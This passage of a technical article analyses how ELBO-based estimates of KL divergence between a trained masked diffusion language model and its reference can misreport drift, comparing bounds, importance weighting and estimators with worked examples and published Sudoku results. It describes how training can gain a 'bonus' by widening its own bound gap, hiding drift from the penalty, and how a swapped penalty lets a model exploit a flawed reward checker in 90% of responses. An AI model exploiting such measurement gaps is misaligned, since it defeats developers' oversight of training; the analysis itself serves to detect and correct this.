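The gap on AA is large because the ELBO gives the two orders equal weight, while nearly every AA comes from one of them. When the model writes AA, the probability that it filled position 1 first is 0.9801/(0.9801 + 0.005), or 99.5%. The KL divergence from the ELBO's 50–50 split to the true 99.5–0.5 split is 1.95 nats, which equals the gap, as the general identity in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) implies.

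The effect also occurs in longer text. Suppose a text of 256 letters consists of 128 such pairs, all independent, and the sampler fills all the positions in random order. Likelihoods multiply across pairs, so every quantity in nats grows by a factor of 128. The true divergence becomes 79 nats, and the measured divergence becomes −167 nats.

It is just as easy to construct a case where the measured divergence is small and positive. A developer is less likely to notice this error than a negative value, because the result looks normal. Add two more letters to the original pair and let the trained model always write A for both, in any order. The reference model writes that pair a quarter of the time, and there is no gap between the bound and the true likelihood for these letters, so they add log 4 = 1.386 nats to both the true and the measured divergence. The measured divergence is now 0.08 nats,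 and the true one is 2.00. Under the rare-behaviour bound, a divergence of 0.08 nats would limit a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 1% of responses, while 2.00 nats would limit it to about 18%.

### A ceiling on the true divergence

A measurement that can only be too high needs an upper bound on the trained model's log-likelihood and a lower bound on the reference model's. If U_π(y) is never below log π(y), then

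KL(π, π_ref) ≤ E[U_π(y) − L_ref(y)]

with the average again over the trained model's texts. Swapping the roles gives a floor. The possible substitutions are:

| Trained model | Reference model | Error in the divergence | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | L_ref | +E[g_ref] | a ceiling |
| L_π | exact | −E[g_π] | a floor |
| L_π | L_ref | E[g_ref] − E[g_π] | neither |
| U_π | L_ref | zero or more | a ceiling |
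| L_π | U_ref | zero or less | a floor |

An upper bound is harder to obtain than an ELBO. The general method is to raise the ratio π(z, y)/q(z) to a power s ≥ 1, average over paths z, take the logarithm, and divide by s. Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound because raising to the power s is convex. Jiang and colleagues note that this quantity is typically intractable for diffusion models, since the logarithm is outside an average over whole paths and does not split into a sum over steps.

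Wang and colleagues derive an alternative for masked models. For each word of the text, it takes the probabilities the network gives that word under different maskings, raises them to the power s, averages them, and takes the s-th root. U_π(y) is the sum of the logarithms of these results, plus a constant independent of the model's parameters.

With two letters and s = 2, the constant is zero and the bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first letter of AA has a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.5 in the other, with a root mean square of 0.784. The second letter has 0.99 and 0.01, with a root mean square of 0.700. Their product, 0.549, is an upper bound on the true probability of 0.493. The same calculation gives 0.549 for BB, 0.490 for AB and 0.125 for BA. The last two are far too high, but they have little weight in the average because the model rarely generates those texts.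 The average of U_π is −0.608, and subtracting L_ref gives a ceiling of 0.78 nats, not far above the true 0.62.

The constant is zero when s is at least the number of words, but it matters at lower powers. Wang and colleagues drop it from their training formula at every s because it doesn't affect the gradient. Without it, however, the formula is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. At s = 1.5, the shortened formula gives AA a probability of 0.478, below the true 0.493. At s = 1, it gives a supposed upper bound on the divergence of 0.39 nats, which is below the true value.

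For a text of 256 words, a guaranteed ceiling from this formula needs s = 256, and with such a high power the result for each word is close to the highest probability it receives under any masking. If the network gives a word 0.9 under one masking in a hundred and 0.01 under the rest, the ordinary average is about 0.02, but the formula returns 0.88. A sum of 256 such overestimates could easily exceed any divergence worth measuring. An estimate of the average from a few random maskings would usually miss the one in a hundred and be too low, so it could not serve as a ceiling.

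Another upper bound on the divergence comes from research on robot control. In *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv train diffusion models that choose a robot's actions, and they want to limit the KL divergence of those actions from a target distribution. The probability of a finished action is intractable, so they compare whole chains of denoising steps. Discarding the intermediate steps can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between chains is an upper bound on the divergence between actions. For text, the corresponding quantity is the path divergence. Sanokowski and colleagues caution that an update can lower the bound without lowering the true divergence, but a low bound does guarantee a low divergence.

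### What a negative reading proves

A true KL divergence is never negative, so the gap identity turns a negative reading into evidence about the gaps. Rearranging it gives

E[g_π] − E[g_ref] = KL(π, π_ref) − measured divergence ≥ −(measured divergence)

A reading of −1.31 nats therefore means that the trained model's average gap must exceed the reference model's by at least 1.31 nats. In the two-letter model, the excess is 1.92 nats, and the true drift of 0.62 nats accounts for the amount above 1.31. The reference model's gap cannot be negative, so the trained model's gap must also be at least 1.31 nats.

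The proof concerns the average over all the trained model's texts. A small batch can have a negative mean by chance, even with exact likelihoods, so a developer should check that the mean is negative by more than its sampling error.

The texts must also come from the distribution whose likelihood the ELBO bounds. If they come from some other distribution μ, the expected reading is

KL(μ, π_ref) − KL(μ, π) + E_μ[g_ref] − E_μ[g_π]

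where E_μ is an average over texts from μ. The extra term, KL(μ, π), lowers the reading just as the trained model's gap does. It can make the reading negative even if both gaps are zero.

This complicates the clearest published example, a Sudoku experiment in which Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B with the plain ELBO difference as the KL estimate. The estimate fell far below zero, the gradients exploded, and the reward collapsed to zero partway through the run. They attribute the collapse to the estimator's gradient, which has an expected value of zero with exact likelihoods and so does not keep the model near the reference.

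A growing gap would also produce negative readings, but two features of their set-up bring in the extra term. They made eight updates on each batch of texts, so for most updates the texts came from a slightly older version of the model. Their sampler for LLaDA also filled positions by confidence within blocks of 32 tokens, while the ELBO is for a sampler that fills them in random order. The run shows that the reading had stopped measuring drift, but not how much of the error came from the gap.

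A positive reading offers no comparable proof, because it could come from either a small drift with equal gaps or a large drift with a larger gap in the trained model than in the reference.

### A bonus for looseness

Training against the measured divergence goes further than misreporting drift, because the error becomes part of what the model optimises. Putting the identity into the penalised objective gives

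E[r(y)] − β · (measured divergence) = E[r(y) − β · g_ref(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) + β · E[g_π(y)]

The right side is the true penalised objective with two changes. It subtracts β · g_ref(y) for each text y the model writes, and it adds β times the model's own average gap in nats.

The charge changes which texts the model prefers. If the trained model's gap is zero, the bonus disappears, and the algebra that gave the optimum for exact likelihoods now gives

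π(y) = exp(L_ref(y)) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z again making the probabilities add up to 1. The only change is that exp(L_ref(y)) has replaced π_ref(y). If the reference model were the one in the "in Paris" example, the phrase would count as having a reference probability of 0.04 instead of 0.05. A text on which the reference model has a gap of 3 nats loses a factor of 20 relative to a text with no gap. The factor is the same at every β, because the charge scales with β along with the rest of the penalty.

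So the model shifts away from texts on which the reference model's filling orders conflict, whether or not those texts are bad, and it would do so even with no reward. But the shift is limited. If the reward is zero and the trained model has no gap, the optimum's KL divergence from the reference model is at most the reference model's average gap on its own texts. A developer who knows this gap is small can ignore the distortion.

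The bonus has no such limit. A KL penalty lowers L_π(y) on texts that the trained model writes too often compared with the reference model. This is meant to make those texts less likely, but L_π(y) also falls if log π(y) stays the same and the gap between the two widens. Jiang and colleagues describe the same effect for texts with below-average rewards, where training lowers the ELBO because of the reward rather than the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues also note that minimising the ELBO does not guarantee a lower likelihood.

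In the two-letter model with β = 0.1, the true penalty is 0.062. The measured divergence is negative, so the measured penalty adds 0.131 to the objective. If all four texts have the same reward, this model scores below the reference model on the true objective but above it on the measured one.

The model can increase the bonus without noticeably changing its output. If the probabilities of 0.01 become 0.000001 and those of 0.99 become 0.999999, the model still writes AA and BB about half the time each, and the true divergence rises only to 0.69 nats. But the measured divergence falls to −5.87, and the bonus exceeds the true penalty by 0.59, more than half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. Each further tenfold reduction in the small probabilities adds another 0.115, so a network that can push probabilities arbitrarily close to zero can raise this objective without limit.

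The bonus also breaks the limit that a fixed β sets on the KL divergence with exact likelihoods, which is the gain in reward divided by β. With ELBOs, the argument behind that limit applies only to the measured divergence, because the starting network has a measured divergence of zero. The true divergence then satisfies

KL(π, π_ref) ≤ (gain in reward)/β + E[g_π] − E[g_ref]

For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit changes from 10 nats to 10 nats plus the amount by which the trained model's gap exceeds the reference model's. Raising β lowers the first term but raises the bonus for increasing the second.

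Training will not necessarily lead to the bonus. An optimiser that starts from a network with a small gap and takes small steps may never produce conflicts this extreme. Whether real runs produce them is an empirical question, but the objective does not discourage them.

An upper bound for the trained model reverses the incentive. With U_π in place of L_π, the objective becomes

E[r(y) − β · g_ref(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) − β · E[U_π(y) − log π(y)]

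The last term now penalises loose bounds, and the whole expression never exceeds the true penalised objective. This guarantee requires a valid U_π, so it does not cover the shortened formula at low powers.

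## Measuring how loose the bound is

A developer who logs a divergence computed from ELBOs can check how far off it may be by measuring the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. For a text of a few words, some extra passes through the network can determine the true log-likelihood. For longer texts, the methods that are practical to run mostly give a minimum for the gap. On one widely used small masked diffusion model, that minimum is about 20 nats for 128 tokens.

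### Disagreement between filling orders

For any path z that ends in the text y, define w(z) = π(z, y) / q(z). With the random-order sampler, a path is an order of filling, every order has the same q(z), and w(z) is simply the product of the probabilities that the network gives the words along that order. Since π(z, y) = π(y) · π(z | y), where π(z | y) is the probability that the model took path z given that it wrote y,

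log w(z) = log π(y) + log π(z | y) − log q(z)

Averaging both sides over paths drawn from q gives the ELBO on the left and log π(y) minus the KL divergence from q to π(z | y) on the right. That KL divergence is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The two are therefore equal if and only if q and π(z | y) agree, as Pauline, Höppe and colleagues (2025) state in *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces*.

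For random-order filling, q gives every order the same probability, while π(z | y) gives each order a probability proportional to w(z). The two distributions are equal only if w(z) is the same for every order. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) prove this for masked diffusion models in *DUEL*.

If w varies only a little, the gap is roughly half the variance of log w across orders. In the "in Paris" example, this rule gives 0.24 nats, and the actual gap is 0.22. A developer can make a first estimate of the gap by scoring a text along a few dozen random orders and looking at the spread. The rule fails once the orders differ by several nats. For AA in the two-letter model, it gives 3.48 nats, but the actual gap is 1.95.

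### Averaging before taking the logarithm

The true probability π(y) is the average of w over all orders, while the ELBO averages log w. An importance-weighted bound lies between the two. It draws K orders, averages their w, and only then takes the logarithm:

L_K(y) = E[log((w(z₁) + … + w(z_K)) / K)]

With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced the bound in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) and proved that drawing more samples never loosens it. As K grows, the bound converges to log π(y).

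For AA, one order gives w = 0.9801 and the other 0.005. Two independent draws pick the first order twice a quarter of the time, the second twice a quarter of the time, and one of each otherwise, so

L₂ = ¼ log 0.9801 + ½ log 0.4926 + ¼ log 0.005 = −1.68

The ELBO was −2.66 and the true value is −0.71, so one extra draw removes half the gap.

Domke and Sheldon's *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains why averaging helps. If a positive random number R has mean π(y), then log R falls below log π(y) on average, and the shortfall is small when R rarely strays far from its mean. Averaging K draws concentrates R. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the rate:

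log π(y) − L_K(y) ≈ χ² / (2K)

where χ² is the variance of w divided by the square of its mean. It is also the chi-squared divergence of the model's true path distribution from q. For AA it is 0.98, so the formula predicts a remaining gap of 0.06 nats at K = 8, when the actual one is 0.085. At K = 100 both are about 0.005.

The leading error shrinks as 1/K, so bounds at two values of K are enough to cancel it. *Debiasing Evidence Approximations* (Nowozin, 2018) develops corrections of this kind, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. For AA, 2L₈ − L₄ removes the 1/K term and gives −0.56, which is above the true value.

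*Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) interprets the bound as an ordinary ELBO with a better q. Sampling from this q means drawing K orders and keeping one with probability proportional to its w. When the model produces AA, it takes the first order 99.5% of the time. With K = 2, the better q picks that order 75% of the time, up from 50%.

The method also works for models without masks. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the same formula for a model that decodes text from a hidden vector, with w computed from the decoder, the prior over vectors and the encoder. The formula requires a decoder that can compute the probability of the text exactly.

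#### Orders, not maskings

Training code for diffusion models usually estimates the ELBO from a few random maskings, each scaled up by N / l. Exponentiating these estimates, averaging them and taking the logarithm doesn't give a bound, because importance weighting requires numbers whose average is π(y), and the exponentiated estimates don't meet that requirement.

The text BA in the two-letter model shows the error. Both orders give it a probability of 0.005, so its ELBO is exact at −5.30. If one letter is hidden, the network gives that letter a probability of 0.5, and doubling its logarithm turns this into 0.25. If both are hidden, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The average of 0.25 and 0.0001 is 0.125, whose logarithm is −2.08, so the supposed lower bound is 3.2 nats too high.

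A valid estimate has to follow whole orders, and a standard masked model needs one pass per step of each order. *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) gives the total as 1 + M(K − 1) passes for M orders of K steps, because all orders share the first pass, when everything is hidden. A single text therefore takes 25 passes with four steps and eight orders, and about 255,000 with 256 one-word steps and 1,000 orders.

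#### How many orders a long text needs

The 1/K rule applies only when K is well above χ², and χ² grows exponentially with the gap. If log w is normally distributed across orders and the ELBO's gap is g nats, then χ² is about exp(2g). A gap of 5 nats therefore requires more than 22,000 orders, and a gap of 10 nats requires more than 485 million.

For the text of 128 independent letter pairs, the ELBO's gap is 250 nats if every pair is AA or BB. The whole text is likely under an order only if that order fills the right letter first in all 128 pairs, and a random order does so with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. With K = 1,000 random orders, importance weighting recovers about 90 of the 250 nats. The bound improves so slowly with K at this point that its curve can look flat between K = 500 and K = 1,000 even though the gap has not closed.

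#### Whether a tighter bound is worse for training

*Tighter Variational Bounds Are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) concerns models that train q as a second network, so its result isn't a general reason to avoid large K. According to the summary in *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018), raising K lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of that network's gradient. As K grows, the bound depends less on q, so the useful part of q's gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

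In a masked diffusion model with a fixed masking process, q has no parameters to train, so this harm can't occur. It could occur if a developer trained a network to propose filling orders. In the same analysis, the signal-to-noise ratio for the generating network's parameters improves as K increases.

A large K can still waste computation in training. *Train the Sampler You Run* gives the gradient as a weighted average over orders, with each order's weight proportional to its w. On a long text, w can differ by many powers of ten between orders. One order then gets nearly all the weight, and computing the others has almost no effect on the gradient.

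### Upper bounds and their estimates

A ceiling on the true divergence requires an upper bound on the trained model's log-likelihood. Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, square w before averaging:

U(y) = ½ log E_q[w(z)²] = log π(y) + ½ log(1 + χ²)

The χ² is the same quantity that sets the error of the importance-weighted bound. For AA,

U = ½ log((0.9801² + 0.005²) / 2) = −0.37

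which is 0.34 nats above the true value. Powers other than 2 give the general Rényi family, whose gap Jiang and colleagues describe as a Rényi-type discrepancy between path distributions. In the two-letter model, using this U for the trained model gives a ceiling of 0.95 nats on the divergence, which is truly 0.62.

U is an upper bound only if the average is taken over all orders. If the average is estimated from a sample of orders, the estimate of U is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. With one sampled order, ½ log w² equals log w, so the estimate of the upper bound has the same mean as the lower bound, the ELBO, which is −2.66. The mean rises to −1.51 with two orders and passes the true value of −0.71 only with four, where it is −0.69.

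A developer who subtracts L_ref from such an estimate would report a supposed upper bound that is lower than the true divergence. Using more orders helps, but squaring w makes the average depend even more on rare orders, so on a long text the estimate can stay below the true value at any K that is practical to compute.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the word-by-word upper bound that they use for training. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a straight line, using log x ≤ x − 1. Applying a straight line before or after averaging gives the same result, so the estimate is unbiased, but the bound is looser and performed worse in their experiments. For whole orders, it can be much looser. On AA the straight line gives −0.26 instead of −0.37, but for a text with a log-likelihood of −500, the average of w² is practically zero and the bound is −0.5.

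### Using the path that produced the text

A KL penalty averages over texts that the trained model has just written, and this makes a better upper bound available. If the developer keeps the order in which the model filled in a text, that order is an exact draw from π(z | y). Averaging the identity for log w(z) over such draws, instead of draws from q, gives

E[log w(z)] = log π(y) + KL(π(z | y), q)

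The extra term now has a plus sign, so the log-probability of the text along the path that produced it is, on average, an upper bound on log π(y). A finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of this bound because the estimate never takes the logarithm of an average.

For AA, this bound is −0.05, looser than the chi-squared one. It tightens if the developer adds K − 1 fresh random orders, averages all K values of w and takes the logarithm. The expected result stays above log π(y) and converges to it as K grows. The table compares the three approaches on AA, where the true value is −0.71:

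| Orders K | Lower bound L_K | Upper bound using the generation path | Mean estimate of the chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.66 | −0.05 | −2.66 |
| 2 | −1.68 | −0.38 | −1.51 |
| 4 | −1.02 | −0.56 | −0.69 |
| 8 | −0.79 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The same calculation corrects the negative divergence estimate for the two-letter model, where the plain ELBO difference was −1.31 nats. The reference model has no gap in that example, so with eight orders per text the two bounds place the true divergence between 0.53 and 0.68 nats.

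The reference model generally has a gap too. It didn't write the texts, so there is no exact sample of its path, and this method gives only a lower bound on its likelihood. That is all we need from the reference model to put an upper bound on the divergence.

The method works only if the recorded path comes from the sampler whose likelihood the ELBO bounds. That sampler fills one position at a time in random order and draws tokens from the network's unmodified probabilities. A developer who normally uses a confidence-based sampler would have to generate a separate batch for the measurement, and the result would describe the random-order sampler's drift.

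Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) based bidirectional Monte Carlo on the same observation, that the hidden variables behind the data are known when the model has generated the data. Their paper, *Sandwiching the Marginal Likelihood Using Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, combines this observation with annealed importance sampling, which works better on long texts than independent random orders do.

Annealing starts from a random order and improves it gradually. At each stage, the algorithm proposes small changes, such as swapping two neighbouring positions, and accepts or rejects them so that orders appear in proportion to w raised to a power. The power rises in small steps from 0, where all orders are equally likely, to 1, where they follow π(z | y). In the text of 128 letter pairs, swaps can correct one pair at a time, so the algorithm doesn't have to get all 128 right at once. Swapping neighbours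 changes only one of the partly masked texts along the order, so it requires one new pass.

Each time the power rises, the algorithm multiplies a running weight by w of the current order, raised to the size of the increase. The final weight has mean π(y), so its logarithm is a lower bound on log π(y) on average. By Markov's inequality, the logarithm from a single run exceeds log π(y) by 3 nats or more at most 5% of the time. Running the procedure backwards from the recorded generation path gives an upper bound on average, which falls below log π(y) by 3 nats or more at most 5% of the time. If the two bounds are 1 nat apart on average, each is at most 1 nat from log π(y) on average. The developer can therefore tell from a wide gap that the annealing was too fast or the orders were too hard to rearrange.

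#### A check on the weights

Plain importance weighting has no such built-in warning. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, offer one for variational methods generally. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights in a sample and check its shape parameter k. A larger k means a heavier tail, so the average depends more on a few draws. They treat k above about 0.7 as a sign that q is too far from the true distribution for the weights to be reliable.

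For a masked model, w can't exceed 1, so its variance is always finite. At practical sample sizes, the fitted k can still show that the average has not settled. A high k is a good reason to distrust L_K as an estimate of log π(y), although L_K remains a valid lower bound in expectation. A low k is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. If one order in a million accounts for nearly all of the text's probability, 1,000 sampled orders will almost certainly miss it, and their weights can still give a low k.

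### Gaps measured on real models

Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurements on language models in *Esoteric Language Models*. They compute the importance-weighted bound for MDLM, a standard small masked diffusion model, and for their own Eso-LMs. An Eso-LM restricts which positions each token can attend to, so one pass scores a text along a whole token order. MDLM needs one pass per token, or 128,000 passes to score a 128-token text along 1,000 orders.

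They report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities is the difference per token in nats. Multiplying by the length gives the difference per text:

| Model and test texts | Tokens | Orders K | Perplexity, ELBO | Perplexity, K orders | Minimum gap per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, One Billion Words | 128 | 1,000 | 31.78 | 26.82 | 22 nats |
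| Eso-LM, all diffusion, One Billion Words | 128 | 5,000 | 36.12 | 31.65 | 17 nats |
| Eso-LM, all diffusion, OpenWebText | 1,024 | 1,000 | 30.06 | 29.31 | 26 nats |
| Eso-LM, one-eighth diffusion, OpenWebText | 1,024 | 1,000 | 21.92 | 20.53 | 67 nats |

The ELBO figure for MDLM comes from earlier work. Sahoo and colleagues' own one-order estimate is 31.19, which lowers the gap to 19 nats.

They call the results for large K exact likelihoods, but the average is exact only in the limit. For any finite K it is still a lower bound, so the true gaps are at least as large as those in the last column. On One Billion Words, the Eso-LMs' perplexity was still falling between 1,000 and 5,000 orders.

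The OpenWebText figures probably understate the gap by more. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the difference in perplexity is smaller there because the context is longer, but 1,000 orders are also a poorer sample for a longer text. When they scored one OpenWebText text in 100 random orders, the standard deviation was 0.03 nats per token, or about 31 nats over 1,024 tokens. With differences that large, a few orders dominate the average, and the sample may not include them.

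The one-eighth model writes an average of an eighth of its tokens by diffusion and the rest from left to right. On OpenWebText, its measured gap is larger than the all-diffusion model's, although Sahoo and colleagues describe the gap as shrinking as models become more autoregressive. Both measurements are minimums, so the true gaps could still follow that trend.

#### Differences that include a change of sampler

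Turok and colleagues report figures for a much larger model, LLaDA-8B, but these don't measure the gap alone. The figures come from scoring texts under samplers that choose positions by a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident position first. Such a rule permits only one path to a given text, so the likelihood is exact. On three collections of text, the exact perplexity under the confidence rule is 5–8% below the ELBO's, a difference of 0.05–0.08 nats per token, or 109–166 nats over the model's full length of 2,048 tokens.

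The ELBO, however, bounds the likelihood of the random-order sampler. Subtracting it from the exact log-likelihood under the confidence rule therefore gives the bound gap plus the difference between the two samplers' log-likelihoods, which can be positive or negative. For MDLM on Lambada, the exact perplexity under the confidence rule was 48.42, and the perplexity computed from the ELBO was 48.29. If both described the same sampler, the ELBO's perplexity could not be the lower of the two.

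The sampler can contribute much more error than the gap does. Turok and colleagues scored a small block diffusion model whose ELBO gave a perplexity of 23.52. When the sampler filled two tokens per pass, the best of four sampling rules had an exact perplexity of 32.33. The ELBO was then 0.32 nats per token higher than the log-likelihood of the sampler in use, or 326 nats over 1,024 tokens, and a perfectly tight bound would not have removed that error.

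### Why researchers disagree about tightness

These measurements help with a disagreement about how tight the ELBO is. Ou and colleagues call it empirically tight, while Tang and colleagues, in the GDSD paper, call its gap non-negligible. Neither group based its claim on its own measurement of the gap.

The good perplexity that Ou and colleagues cite as part of their evidence does limit the gap, since a model's true average loss on human text can't be lower than the entropy of that text. But the limit is loose. On One Billion Words, an autoregressive model of similar size has a perplexity of 22.83 against MDLM's 31.78, a difference of 42 nats per text. This comparison allows a gap of 42 nats or more unless the entropy is known to be close to the loss of a better model. The measured gap of about 20 nats is 5% of the text's total log-likelihood, which is small enough to matter little when ranking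 models.

The training failures that Tang and colleagues cite are good evidence that the method as a whole has a problem, but they don't show that the gap caused it, because the random-order ELBO also didn't match the sampler in use.

*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) supports the optimistic side by claiming that, in continuous time, the ELBO's bias is negligible for a well-trained model. In continuous time, the sampler takes infinitely small steps and so never fills two positions at once. This removes the error from filling several words independently, but it leaves the disagreement between orders. MDLM's 20-nat gap is in this same continuous-time bound, so the claim depends on how well trained the model has to be.

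If a model is perfectly trained, so that it is the best possible denoiser, its losses summed over masking levels give the exact log-probability of a text. *Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity. It is the discrete counterpart of a result for Gaussian noise in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023), which also holds for the best possible denoiser. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) calls the discrete identity the "oracle case" and extends it to arbitrary models.

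The identity describes the distribution that the data came from. If a developer puts a trained network's losses into the formula instead, the result is that network's ELBO, which isn't guaranteed to equal the network's own log-likelihood. Turok and colleagues likewise restrict the identity to the optimal denoiser. The identity therefore can't show that the ELBO is tight for a model that has moved away from any optimum of the denoising loss during training, as can happen with reinforcement learning.

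*Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that ELBOs of models with different hidden structures aren't comparable, because the gap between an ELBO and the log-likelihood depends on both the model's true path distribution and the assumed one. A trained model and its reference usually share an architecture and a masking process, so their ELBOs are more comparable than those of two unrelated models, but their path distributions can still differ.

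All the measured gaps above come from pretrained models on human-written text. A KL penalty depends on the difference between two models' gaps on text that the trained model wrote after reinforcement learning, which none of these works measures. Short answers are the practical place to start, because scoring a 32-token answer in 64 orders takes about 2,000 passes per model. If L₆₄ − L₁ for the trained model grows from checkpoint to checkpoint on its own answers, its minimum gap is growing, and the logged divergence may understate drift by a growing amount.

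## Choosing the likelihood substitute and the divergence estimator

A close estimate of log π(y) can take thousands of passes through the network, which is too slow for a training run that scores every text several times. Developers therefore use a faster substitute that takes one or a few passes. They also need an estimator, the formula that turns the two models' scores into a penalty. Some common combinations of substitute and estimator barely restrain the model, and a few push it away from the reference.

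### Three substitutes for the log-likelihood

The cheapest substitute comes from d1, an early reinforcement-learning method for masked diffusion models. Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give its formula. d1 hides the whole response, runs the network once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's words:

one-step score = Σ log p(word | prompt, response fully masked)

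d1 masks random words of the prompt and averages the score over those maskings. The score is a mean-field approximation, which treats the words as independent of one another given the prompt.

The one-step score is the exact log-likelihood of a sampler that fills every position at once. For a sampler that takes several steps, it is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. The two-letter model from earlier shows errors in both directions:

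| Text | log π(y) | ELBO | One-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.71 | −2.66 | −4.62 |
| AB | −4.62 | −4.62 | −0.02 |
| BA | −5.30 | −5.30 | −9.21 |
| BB | −0.71 | −2.66 | −4.62 |

The model writes AB about once in a hundred texts, but the one-step score gives AB a probability of 98%, because A is likely in position 1 and B is likely in position 2 when nothing else is visible. Using this score for the trained model gives a measured divergence of −3.21 nats, compared with −1.31 using the ELBO and a true value of 0.62.

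A penalty based on the one-step score directly restrains only the predictions the network makes when the response is fully hidden. The network makes most of its choices with some words already visible, and those predictions can change without changing the score.

A second substitute splits the ELBO, which is a sum over tokens, into one share per token. Each share is the token's weighted log-probability averaged over random maskings. UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO, two methods described by Ou and colleagues, use these shares where an autoregressive model would use the probability of a token given the tokens before it. The shares add up to a lower bound on log π(y), but a single share does not bound any conditional probability.

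Even the sum stops being a lower bound if the code leaves out the weight 1/t, and Ou and colleagues note that UniGRPO leaves it out. For BA, the unweighted sum is −3.30, which is higher than the log-probability of −5.30.

Splitting the ELBO greatly changes a penalty that squares the differences between the two models, but has no effect on one that only adds them up. If each of 256 words has a difference of 0.01 nats, half the square of the total is 3.3, while half the sum of the squares is 0.013.

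The whole-sequence ELBO is the only one of these substitutes that is always a bound.

### The substitutes on Sudoku

Ou and colleagues compared four substitutes by training LLaDA-8B on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They estimated each ELBO from two random maskings and made eight updates per batch of texts. The four runs differed in how they computed the probability ratio that weights each text in the reward part of the objective:

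| | One-step score | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio for each token | failed to learn effectively | promising start, then instability and collapse |
| One ratio for the whole text | failed to learn effectively | fast, stable learning and the highest reward |

The comparison varied the likelihood substitute in the reward part, so it shows which substitute gives a usable learning signal but not which one keeps a model near its reference.

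In the final evaluation, with 256-token responses, d1 solved 24.1% of the puzzles and Ou and colleagues' method, ESPO, solved 84.7%. The two methods also used different divergence estimators. When Ou and colleagues reran d1 with ESPO's estimator, d1 solved 23.1%, so the estimator was not the main cause of the difference.

A second group found the same ranking with smaller gains on Sudoku. Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, call the one-step score "severely biased" and use the whole-sequence ELBO in their method, GDPO. With responses of 256 tokens, the results for LLaDA-8B were:

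| Substitute | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| One-step score (d1) | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| Token scores from paired maskings (coupled-GRPO) | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| Whole-sequence ELBO (GDPO) | 67.2% | 24.2% |

The whole-sequence ELBO alone is therefore not enough to produce ESPO's Sudoku score. Rojas and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times lower on Sudoku, and their prompt had no solved example, while ESPO's had one.

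### Three estimators with exact likelihoods

For a text y drawn from the trained model, write d = log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Three estimators of the KL divergence are in common use, and all of them appear in a blog post by John Schulman:

- k1 = d
- k2 = d²/2
- k3 = exp(−d) − 1 + d

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. k3 has the same average, because exp(−d) is π_ref(y)/π(y), which averages to 1 as long as the trained model can still write everything the reference model can. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative for any single text, and it usually varies less. k2 is biased, but its average is close to the KL divergence when the two models are close.

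An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. The KL divergence depends on the model's parameters in two ways, through the value of d for each text and through how often the model writes each text. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

where k is any estimator with the right average. Code that puts the estimator in the loss differentiates it on texts that are already written, so it computes only E[∇k]. Code that subtracts the estimator from the reward computes only E[k · ∇log π(y)].

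Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator does in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, do the same for k1 and k3 in both places. The table adds k2 in the reward, which follows from the same formula. The numbers are for a model that writes A or B with probability 1/2 each, with a reference model that writes A 90% of the time. The gradients are with respect to the log-odds of A:

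| Estimator | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | correct (0.51) | zero | correct (−0.55) |
| k2 | biased (0.73) | correct (−0.55) | biased (−0.28) |
| k3 | correct (0.51) | gradient of KL(π_ref, π) (−0.40) | biased (−0.15) |

k1 has no effect on average in the loss because probabilities always add up to 1, which makes E[∇log π(y)] zero. k2 has the correct gradient there because the derivative of d²/2 is d · ∇log π(y), exactly what k1 contributes in the reward.

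#### What k3 does to rare behaviour

In the loss, k3 minimises the KL divergence with the two models swapped. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against a group of responses to the same prompt, uses k3 this way. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum offers much less protection against rare behaviour. Take the flawed checker from earlier, which gives a reward of 1 to an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million responses. At β = 0.1, the optimal model under the ordinary KL penalty uses the exploit in 2.2% of responses. Under the swapped penalty it uses the exploit in 90%, at a true divergence of 12.1 nats. The swapped divergence averages over the reference model's texts, which almost never contain the exploit, so the penalty barely registers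 it.

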